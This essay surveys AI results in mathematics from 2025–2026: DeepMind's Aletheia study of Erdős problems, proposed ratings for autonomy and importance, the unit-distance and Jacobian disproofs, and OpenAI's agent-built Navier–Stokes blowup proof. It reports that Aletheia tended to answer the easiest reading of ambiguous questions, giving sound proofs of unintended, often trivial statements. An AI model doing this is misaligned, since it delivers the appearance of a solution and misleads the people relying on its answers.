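These cases were successes that people had chosen to announce. To find out how often a model succeeds, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia between 2 and 9 December 2025 on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia uses the company's Gemini model to write, check and revise solutions in ordinary language. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the study.

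Aletheia judged 212 of its own answers to be potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the problem at hand, quickly weeded out bad answers, and specialists then examined what was left. The final verdicts were:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a misreading of the question | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 |
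| Correct and apparently new, at least in part | 4 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

The 50 misreadings matter most for anyone who relies on computer checks. The solutions were logically sound, so formal versions could have passed Lean, but they answered questions Erdős obviously hadn't intended, often trivial ones. The team found that when a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to answer the easiest reading.

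For five of the nine known results, Aletheia found a published solution. For the other four it produced its own argument, and people discovered only later that the answer was already known. The team searched the records of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not copied these, but a model can also absorb a proof during training and reproduce it without attribution, which Lean can't detect. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism" and consider it very likely for problem 1089, where Aletheia never opened the Bannais' 1981 paper but repeatedly mentioned its sequel.

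The number of solutions counted as new fell as more people looked at them. Soon after the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a regular on Bloom's site, noticed that Aletheia's construction for problem 935 was the same as one he had posted in November under a different problem. He had posted it too late for the model to have seen it in training, and Aletheia had not opened that page, so it had rediscovered the construction independently. The team cut its count to five on 5 February, and six days later Google DeepMind (2026) announced four.

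Two of those four solutions, for problems 654 and 1040, are partial. The best of the four was for problem 1051, which asks whether the sum of 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) must be irrational when the whole numbers aₙ increase fast enough, roughly by squaring at each step. Aletheia proved that it must, people corrected a minor error in the proof, and Barreto wrote a Lean version. Mathematicians then worked with Aletheia and another Gemini system to generalize the result in a research paper. The team judged that none of the four solutions would have made a research paper by itself.

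The team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. On the Lean community's forum, Yaël Dillies joked that the paper was a long way of saying that Bloom hasn't read every article ever published. That is fair for the nine known results, but it leaves out the failures, which are the most useful part of the study. Aletheia correctly answered the intended question for 13 of 700 problems, or just under 2%, and its answer was new for about 0.6%.

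Later systems did somewhat better. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each. That is about 2.5%, but this team tried only problems already stated in formal language, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

### Tao's record and a scale for results

Terence Tao set up a public wiki to record what AI had contributed to each Erdős problem. It lists new solutions separately from literature searches, formal proofs and other kinds of help, so that a case like the one in October 2025 can't easily be mistaken for a discovery. Tao warns that the problems differ enormously in difficulty, so the number solved means little by itself. He also warns that people rarely report failed attempts, and that some of the problem statements are flawed and a solution may depend on the flaw.

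Other evidence supports each of these warnings. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of attempts, including failures, and found success rates of only 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. With more than 600 problems open, a model with that success rate can still solve several. The same article reports that Tao called problem 281, solved in January with GPT-5.2 Pro, "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. An earlier solution to that problem also turned up, although the model's proof was different.

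The wiki depends on volunteers for updates. When *From Solvers to Research* consulted it on 4 September 2026, the latest data were from 30 June. By August, Tao had stepped back from the Erdős community to focus on other work.

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a more general remedy, which is to give every result separate ratings for autonomy and importance. They complain that AI companies have an obvious incentive to exaggerate, and that mathematicians are also tempted to overstate how much AI helped them because it brings publicity.

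The autonomy rating has three levels. H means that people did the essential mathematics and the AI system helped with things they could have done themselves. C means that both made essential contributions. A means that the AI system produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention. Importance runs from 0 to 4:

- 0: negligible novelty, on the level of a contest problem or an exercise for doctoral students
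- 1: a new result, but not enough for a research paper
- 2: publishable in a reputable research journal
- 3: a major advance, of the kind that the five leading general journals publish
- 4: a landmark, such as Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture

The team rated its solutions to problems 652, 654 and 1040 as A0, its solution to problem 1051 as A1, and the paper generalizing it as C2. The highest rating it gave to autonomous work was A2, for a paper that calculated certain constants in arithmetic geometry. In early 2026, the team said that no autonomous result that it knew of had come close to level 3. This criterion is useful because it was on record before OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture that May.

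The scheme separates two questions that the October 2025 posts had conflated, but neither rating is as clear as it looks. For problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem that the team couldn't find, and people had to replace it with a similar one with different exponents. The team still counted the solution as autonomous because the logic was right. Problem 728 would be harder to rate, since people had reconstructed the question and given the model feedback, and it is debatable whether that help was essential. Level 2 is deliberately wide enough to cover most of what professional mathematicians publish. Google DeepMind was also rating its own work, though it published the prompts and raw answers behind its main results so that others could disagree.

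Bloom's list keeps growing as people solve the problems on it. On 31 October 2025 it had 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open. *Erdős problems in the AI era* lists 1,221 problems as of 17 October 2026, with 576 resolved and 645 open or unresolved. It also counts 318 with a solution in Lean. The number open fell by only 40 in a year because Bloom added 116 problems. These totals include solutions that people found without AI and old solutions that somebody rediscovered, so they don't measure what AI has achieved.

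In August 2026 Bloom chose some of the hardest and most interesting unsolved Erdős problems for Epoch AI's new benchmark. He estimated that AI had so far solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre.

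## Two conjectures disproved in 2026: unit distances and the Jacobian

In early 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers knew of no autonomous AI result that came close to a major advance. That May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Both conjectures were famous, and the disproofs are correct. Mathematicians still disagreed about what the disproofs showed, because a machine might find a counterexample just by trying enough possibilities.

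### How often can one distance occur?

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by choosing a distance that occurs more often in the grid. In a grid of whole-number points, a point far from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 but sixteen at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. Replacing 65 with a larger number can give more neighbours but requires a larger grid, so the total is only about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows.

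Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem's history. In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and he later raised the prize to $500. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. On 16 April 2026 Thomas Bloom included it in a list of the top ten Erdős problems. He wrote the list for people who had concluded from AI's earlier successes that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually, but not within about a month.

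OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof on 20 May. The theorem is that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, some set of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances.

The proof starts from Erdős's grid. Its points can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These numbers have their own primes, and the ordinary prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. Adding a number of length 1 to any point gives a second point one unit away.

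The model replaced the numbers a + bi with number systems of higher and higher degree. A number in a system of degree 2f corresponds to f different points in the plane. The construction takes the numbers whose f points all lie within a disc of fixed radius and keeps one point for each number. In a suitable system, one ordinary prime splits into f pairs of factors. One factor can be chosen from each pair, so the supply of numbers of length 1 grows exponentially with f.

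The number of points in the plane also grows exponentially, to at most Cᶠ for some constant C. If each point has on average at least cᶠ neighbours, with c greater than 1, then the average number of neighbours is at least a fixed power of n:

cᶠ ≥ n^(log c / log C).

Erdős thought this was impossible. Keeping c above 1 is difficult because not every choice of factors produces a usable number, and the numbers may be too thinly spread. Number theorists already knew how to use work by Golod and Shafarevich to build infinite towers of systems that control both problems.

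The exponent in Alon and colleagues' version is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ with one simple choice of tower. Will Sawin soon raised it to 1.014114, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). The upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3, so although Erdős's conjecture is false, his question of how many unit distances n points in the plane can determine remains open.

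### How the proof was found and checked

OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose one it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. Lijie Chen ran it, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Sellke and Sawhney had also run the literature search that OpenAI's staff oversold in October 2025. This time, OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof before announcing the result. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the writing. OpenAI is the paper's only listed author.

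Daniel Litt, one of the outside checkers, wrote that he was soon convinced. He and eight other mathematicians then published the companion paper, which proves the theorem in a few pages. Sawin simplified the argument by using one prime where the model had used many.

Timothy Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He added that no earlier AI proof had come close to that. By his judgment, the result reaches level 3, a major advance, on Google DeepMind's scale of importance. Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Melanie Matchett Wood admired the argument but warned that readers see this success and don't see the incorrect proofs AI has presented as correct.

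### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map sends each point to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in the original coordinates. One example is F(x, y) = (x + y², y). Its inverse, (u, v) → (u − v², v), is also a polynomial map.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches small areas or volumes. For F, the derivatives with respect to x and y are 1 and 2y for the first output, and 0 and 1 for the second, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. For the map (x², y), the determinant is 2x, which is zero where x = 0. The map folds the plane along that line, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) land on the same point.

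If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a polynomial map's determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of variables in 1939. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner published or announced proofs that contained errors. Stephen Smale included the conjecture in his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

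Alpöge posted the counterexample on X on 19 July 2026, during the football World Cup final. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post, in which he thanked his friend Akhil Mathew for asking about the conjecture and his "other close friend fable", the Claude model, for working during the match. Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had therefore suggested the problem, but Alpöge did not explain how he had prompted Claude or what it had produced. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, notes that Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much he guided the model or rate the result for autonomy, as they can with the unit distance proof.

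### Checking the counterexample by hand

The map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

f = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

g = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

h = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To find the determinant, a reader differentiates each of the three with respect to x, y and z. The calculation is easiest to follow where y = 0. After differentiating and then setting y to zero, the nine entries are:

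| | By x | By y | By z |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 3xz | 1 |
| g | 3z | 1 + 6x²z | 3x |
| h | 2 − 3x²z | −3x² | −x³ |

Expanding along the top row gives

−3xz(6x³z − 6x) + (18x⁴z² − 18x²z − 2) = −2.

Every term containing x or z cancels. Keeping y adds many more terms, but they cancel too and the answer is still −2. A computer algebra program can do the full calculation at once.

It remains to find two points with the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4) almost everything vanishes, and the image is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

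f = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

g = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

h = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The image is again (−1/4, 0, 0), and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also maps there. An inverse would have to send this one point back to three different points, which no map can do, so the conjecture is false. Cook, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, points out that this rules out any inverse, not only a polynomial one. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) extends the example to more than three variables by leaving the extra ones unchanged. The two-variable conjecture is still open.

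### Are counterexamples only search?

Gowers first heard about the unit distance result on a video call and mistakenly thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether "it would be all over for mathematicians very soon". He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved the conjecture. A proof would apparently have needed a major new idea, like those that Larry Guth and Nets Katz had used on a related problem about distances. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not say that this had happened.

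The objection is serious because mathematicians want more from a solution than an answer. Bloom noted that the unit distance construction introduced no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University said the Jacobian result mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials". He thought Smale had valued the problem for what people would learn by solving it.

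Comparing these disproofs with proofs is a little unfair, though, because both conjectures are false and so have no proofs. Erdős had also offered his prize for a disproof.

The word "search" also fits the unit distance result badly. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows, so no finite arrangement of points could refute it. The model had to find an infinite family of arrangements and prove a theorem about all of them. The obvious way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one new number system and let the disc grow. Sawin showed that this gives Erdős's original bound for every such system, so a mathematician who tried it would see no reason to continue. The model kept the disc fixed and let the degree of the system grow. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree but considered it "a very scary dynamic"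 that often fails. The model did search through ideas, as people do in research. Arul Shankar, who read its reasoning, reported that it went through a vast array of ideas quickly and became methodical once it reached the right one.

Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why trying polynomials at random would be hopeless. The counterexample has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18. Making that determinant constant means satisfying about 1,300 equations, while three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients in total. But this count doesn't rule out a cleverer search. In the counterexample, replacing x, y and z by x/λ, λy and λ²z multiplies the three outputs by λ², λ and 1/λ. A search limited to maps with this symmetry would have far fewer coefficients to choose. Without a record of Claude's work, nobody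 outside Anthropic can say whether it did something like this.

Another reply is that experts had believed the conjectures and the machine tried to disprove them. This is true of the unit distance conjecture, which Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove. It is less true of the Jacobian conjecture, since Arno van den Essen and two other specialists had suggested years earlier that it might fail in more than two variables. The reply also makes the achievement look smaller in one respect, because a problem is easier than its reputation if people have been trying to prove a false statement. Wood believes that the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper could have found the unit distance counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to bring them together to look for it.

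Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For unit distances, he thought a few hints would help a lot: look for a counterexample, generalize Erdős's grid, and use systems of increasing degree with small primes. He guessed that Guth and Katz's proof would need many more, but admitted that he was "speculating wildly". A later experiment gives some support to his view of unit distances. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the problem without internet access and reached the same central approach in 15 rounds. This shows that another model could find the idea, but the experimenters already knew that the problem had been solved, so it doesn't show that anyone would otherwise have given that model the problem.

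The Jacobian counterexample also has a theory behind it, but other people published that theory. Tao's explanation, published two days after the announcement, starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, and the multiplication map sends all three pairs to the same cubic. If the two parts share no root, a small change can't mix up their roots, so the map is reversible nearby. Tao then fixed one number that measures whether the parts share a root, and one coefficient of the cubic. What remains is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and the map is essentially Alpöge's. Tao called this last step a miracle and said he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

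Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, used the tangent lines of a curve to explain the counterexample, then generalized the method to build others in which a typical point has as many preimages as one likes. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, showed how to find a counterexample using only elementary methods. The counterexample therefore led to theory, which answers part of Blumberg's complaint, but this is not evidence that Claude had any of that theory in mind.

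### What people asked for next

The Jacobian counterexample was much easier to check, since anyone who knows calculus can do it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in the proof checker Isabelle by 20 July. Others had checked it in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London that morning. The unit distance proof needed readers who knew algebraic number theory. Victor Wang, who also co-wrote the companion paper, thought that even a slightly longer proof might have been harder to verify, because people would have been less willing to spend time on the details.

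Both results raised questions about credit. Wood complained that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. A person who left out such references might not know the work, but a model has in some sense seen all of it. After the Jacobian result, Adrian Vasiu said that an AI-written paper about the counterexample had borrowed from a draft he had written with Alexander Borisov and Ofer Gabber, and suggested that models had been trained on the draft. Alpöge said the three should get credit to the extent that their work had come close to the result. Their joint paper, *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem* (2026), disproves several related conjectures.

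After the unit distance result, Gowers wanted to know whether AI could find a proof that needs many hints. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight." After the Jacobian result, Mathew wanted an explanation. "One can check out that it's correct," he told Roytburg, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Buzzard said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because models tend to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. He also said that models were "abysmal" at asking good questions.

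## The Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026

After the Jacobian counterexample in July, Kevin Buzzard said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof. On 8 September, OpenAI released *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a 166-page proof written by an AI system, together with a version in Lean. The proof shows that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was the only earlier solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

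People argued about whether the theorem answered the question mathematicians had in mind, whether the huge amount of computing made it less impressive, and who deserved the credit. Hardly anyone disputed that the theorem was correct.

### The equations

The equations describe an incompressible fluid, such as water, by its velocity u and its pressure p at every point and time. The CMI's official description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, gives them in a form equivalent to this:

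∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

div u = 0

The first equation is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small piece of fluid. The left side is the acceleration. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point. The term (u · ∇)u is the extra change in a piece of fluid's velocity because it moves to a place where the velocity is different. For example, water speeds up as it enters a narrow section of pipe, even if the velocity at each fixed point doesn't change.

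The right side contains three forces. The first, ν∆u, is friction, which evens out differences in velocity between neighbouring pieces of fluid, much as heat conduction evens out differences in temperature. The positive number ν is the viscosity. The second force, −∇p, pushes fluid from high pressure towards low pressure. The third, f, is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed, so as much flows into any region as flows out.

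Because (u · ∇)u contains the velocity twice, a fast flow can make itself faster, while friction slows it down. Mathematicians wanted to know whether friction always keeps solutions from breaking down. Setting ν to zero removes friction and gives the Euler equations. Whether their solutions can break down was also an open question, but it was never a prize problem.

*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022) summarizes earlier results. In two dimensions, smooth solutions always exist. In three dimensions, they exist for all time if the fluid starts slowly enough, and for a short time however it starts. If a solution does break down, the speed must become unbounded. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions always exist in a weaker, averaged sense, but his theorem does not rule out infinite speeds. Later work showed that the points where the speed is infinite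 must be too sparse to form a curve through space and time. Fefferman thought a full answer would probably need "some deep, new ideas".

### Statements A to D

Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four statements, labelled A to D. In all of them the initial velocity must be smooth, meaning differentiable any number of times. In A and C, it must also die away quickly far from the origin. In B and D, the flow instead repeats in every unit cube. A solution counts only if it stays smooth for all time and its total energy stays below a fixed limit.

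- **A:** In ordinary space, with no outside force, every permitted initial velocity leads to a smooth solution that lasts for ever.
- **B:** The same is true of repeating flows.
- **C:** In ordinary space, there is a permitted initial velocity and a smooth outside force for which no such solution exists.
- **D:** The same is true of repeating flows.

Fefferman offered four options to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". In the official text, options C and D both allow a force f, contrary to some press reports that the prize covers only the unforced case (f = 0).

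If A is false, some flow breaks down without any force, and C is true because zero is a permitted force. But A and C could both be true, because a flow might break down only when a force acts on it. A proof of C therefore solves the problem as written but leaves A open.

C is hard to prove because the force has to stay smooth through the moment of breakdown. Without that condition, breakdown would be easy to produce. Suppose the fluid near an axis turns like a solid wheel, and its speed at distance r from the axis is r/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. Pressure supplies the inward force that keeps the fluid moving in circles, and there is no friction because neighbouring pieces don't slide past one another. The outside force only has to speed up the rotation, so its strength is r/(1 − t)². This force also becomes infinite at time 1, so the example does not meet Fefferman's conditions.

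The same trick works for any incompressible flow. One can substitute the velocity into the equation and call whatever is left over the force f. Proving C requires a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f and all its derivatives stay finite.

### Building a singularity in layers

A singularity is a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Opinion began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found evidence that a frictionless fluid in a cylinder forms a singularity if its top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. Their example depends on the cylinder's wall. Fefferman explained that the singularity may come from the fluid's interaction with the wall, whereas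 a singularity without a wall comes from the fluid itself.

Most specialists followed Hou and Luo in looking for singularities by computer and then proving bounds on the numerical error. Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers. By 2023 they had proved that solutions to a version of the Euler equations can break down in open space when a rough outside force acts on the fluid.

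Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, explains their strategy with an abstract equation N(u) = f, where N stands for the equation of motion. Suppose a flow u₁ solves it with a smooth force f₁. Add a rapidly oscillating flow v, chosen so that

N(u₁ + v) − N(u₁) ≈ 0.

The new flow u₁ + v is closer to having a singularity, but the force it needs is almost the same as before. Repeating the step with faster and faster oscillations gives an infinite series of layers, and their sum can become infinite in a finite time. The slower layers make each new layer grow exponentially, so that it dominates shortly before the breakdown. Tao noted in a separate post that the fast layers hardly affect the slow ones. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces can be rough, which kept the method from proving statement C.

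Late on 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample, announced that they had overcome this obstacle for three simpler fluid equations, including the three-dimensional Euler equations. They had worked with several AI models for about a year, and their proofs had passed verification in Lean. That evening Tao wrote that a singularity for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force now looked very feasible in the near future, and that mathematicians should eventually be able to remove the force. OpenAI announced its proof about twelve hours after Buckmaster's announcement.

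### How the vortex breaks the equations

OpenAI proved that for any viscosity, a smooth force can set a resting fluid in motion and drive its speed to infinity at time 1, while its energy stays below a fixed limit. The fluid outside a certain region never moves, so copies of the flow can be placed side by side without touching. Statement D therefore holds as well as C.

The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards as it shrinks and stretches "like spaghetti" (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) gives the rates in terms of s, the time left before the singularity. The radius of the vortex shrinks in proportion to s^(1/2) and its length in proportion to s^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The speed around and along the axis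 grows roughly in proportion to s^(−1/2 − h).

These rates explain how the speed can become infinite while the energy does not. The energy in the vortex is roughly the square of the speed times the square of the radius times the length:

s^(−1 − 2h) × s × s^(1/2 − h) = s^(1/2 − 3h)

Since h is so small, the exponent is positive and the energy in the vortex shrinks to zero. The stretching is also extremely slow. The ratio of length to radius grows like s^(−h), so when s is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ the vortex is still less than ten times as elongated as when s was 1.

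A velocity that grows at this rate has an acceleration of about s^(−3/2 − h), which is far larger than the velocity. The friction term is about as large as the acceleration. These terms have to cancel almost exactly for the outside force to stay smooth.

A symmetrical vortex can't achieve this by itself. According to *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), the vortex leaves a stress that becomes infinite, and OpenAI's construction adds rapid oscillations, called pulses, around the vortex to balance it. An oscillation can average to zero and still carry momentum, because the term (u · ∇)u multiplies the velocity by itself. Two families of pulses together carry the right amount of momentum, and repeated corrections reduce the remaining error. The force left at the end fades so quickly near the singularity that all its derivatives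 are zero there.

C requires that no smooth solution exists, so the last step of the proof is to rule out any solution other than OpenAI's. Two smooth solutions with finite energy and the same initial velocity and force must agree for as long as both exist. Any other solution would therefore become infinite too.

Lean has confirmed the theorem, but people still needed to read the written paper because it does not match the Lean code exactly. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate uses four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the code, and that a bound involving the pressure has a different formula and argument in each. Within twelve weeks, people understood the proof well enough to improve it. By the end of November, Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University had written a two-part explanation of the construction and then a simplified proof of their own. They replaced OpenAI's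 infinite sum of corrections to the vortex with a finite procedure and removed several stages.

### Ten thousand agents

In June, Howlett's *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (2026) reported on new results that seemed to challenge AI's promise on these equations. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August, and it was doing unusually well on mathematics, so they tried it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Noam Brown of OpenAI said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

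The researchers ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code and read a saved copy of the internet. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D. The prompts therefore included the official text, with its option of a force, from the beginning.

The researchers also gave the agents some problems they considered easier, including the Euler equations without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* shows that a frictionless fluid with a smooth initial velocity can break down without an outside force. The result surprised the researchers and led them to decide that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave those agents the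 Euler solution. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

People continued to steer the work. They encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group, which had received such ideas, had grown to about 10,000 agents. It found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model that was already on sale, then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

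By OpenAI's count, the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, more than the $1 million prize.

This result is hard to place on Google DeepMind's scale of autonomy. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so the mathematical ideas apparently came from the agents and the papers they read. But people decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes and chose when to share ideas between groups. If the agents would have failed without those decisions, the result belongs in the middle category, for work to which people and AI both made essential contributions. Only another run without the steering could show whether they would have failed.

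Another possible objection is that OpenAI relied on brute force, given how much computing it used. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would amount to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent, though the actual total was lower because the run started with far fewer agents. In January, Epoch AI had listed reasons why an AI solution might deserve less credit, including the use of a huge computer search in place of insight.

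This objection does not fit the Navier–Stokes proof very well. The four-colour proof includes computer calculations that nobody can read in full. The 130 billion tokens are not part of OpenAI's proof; the agents used them to find an argument that mathematicians can read, criticize and simplify. People also spend a great deal of effort on ideas that fail, and they had worked on this problem for about 90 years.

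The amount of computing matters more for judging what the system can do. We can't infer from one success after such a large run how often the system would succeed at problems of this kind, and OpenAI did not announce solutions to any of the other Millennium problems it had tried. The Euler result is more impressive in this respect because it took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of that upper limit.

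### Is forcing a loophole?

Many people had always thought of the problem as a question about a fluid with no external force acting on it. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes from a June lecture by the specialist Javier Gómez-Serrano, introduces it as a question about smooth initial data, without mentioning a force. In an informal summary of the seven problems, the Clay Mathematics Institute began its Navier–Stokes entry with "Show that", as if solvers only had to prove that solutions exist, though it referred readers to the official statements. The Next Web concluded that the material OpenAI had published limited the claim in ways that the announcement had not.

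The argument that the force is a loophole resembles what Fefferman said about walls. If a resting fluid breaks down only because somebody designed an elaborate force to make it do so, the breakdown may come from the force rather than the fluid. No natural force would have this shape. On this view, C is an easier problem that happened to carry the same prize.

Fefferman does not seem to share this view. "I was thrilled that the problem was solved," he told Quanta Magazine. He had deliberately included the force in C and D as part of the leeway he gave solvers. The problem as written is therefore solved, without any stretching of its wording. People who had always wanted an answer for the unforced case did not move the goalposts by continuing to want one.

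Lei and Ren have since shown that the outside force can be as weak as one likes, and so need not supply much of the energy, if the fluid is already moving at the start. They start from the flow shortly before the singularity forms and magnify the small region around it. When a flow is magnified by a factor of k and its speed and timing are adjusted to match, the equations keep the same form but the force becomes k³ times weaker.

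However, Constantin and colleagues proved that OpenAI's construction does not work without a force. If the force were zero, or more generally analytic in space, which means that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere, the velocity before the breakdown would be analytic too. The innermost part of OpenAI's vortex is perfectly symmetrical about its axis, and an analytic flow that is symmetrical in one small region is symmetrical everywhere. They also proved that a fully symmetrical flow with these rates of growth stays smooth, so there would be no singularity. The pulses outside the core break the symmetry, and they need a force that is smooth but not analytic.

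The force can therefore be tiny, but this construction needs it. The critics were right that OpenAI had left a real question open and that simply deleting the force from the proof would not settle it. They were wrong if they meant that OpenAI had exploited an oversight, because the official text explicitly permits a force and the smoothness requirement makes C very hard.

### The unforced case

That question stayed open for about ten weeks. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in a post titled *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force. They used AI heavily, and the proof came with a Lean version.

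They used a method that specialists had expected to work, rather than refining the layers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The method starts with a computer search for a flow that is approximately discretely self-similar. A discretely self-similar flow repeats itself at moments ever closer to the singularity, each time on a smaller scale and at a higher speed. The computer finds only an approximation, so the second half of the proof shows that an exact solution lies close to it. In a July talk, whose abstract theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted, Buckmaster had described how to make such calculations rigorous. The computer works with intervals guaranteed to contain the true values, so the result includes a proven limit on the error.

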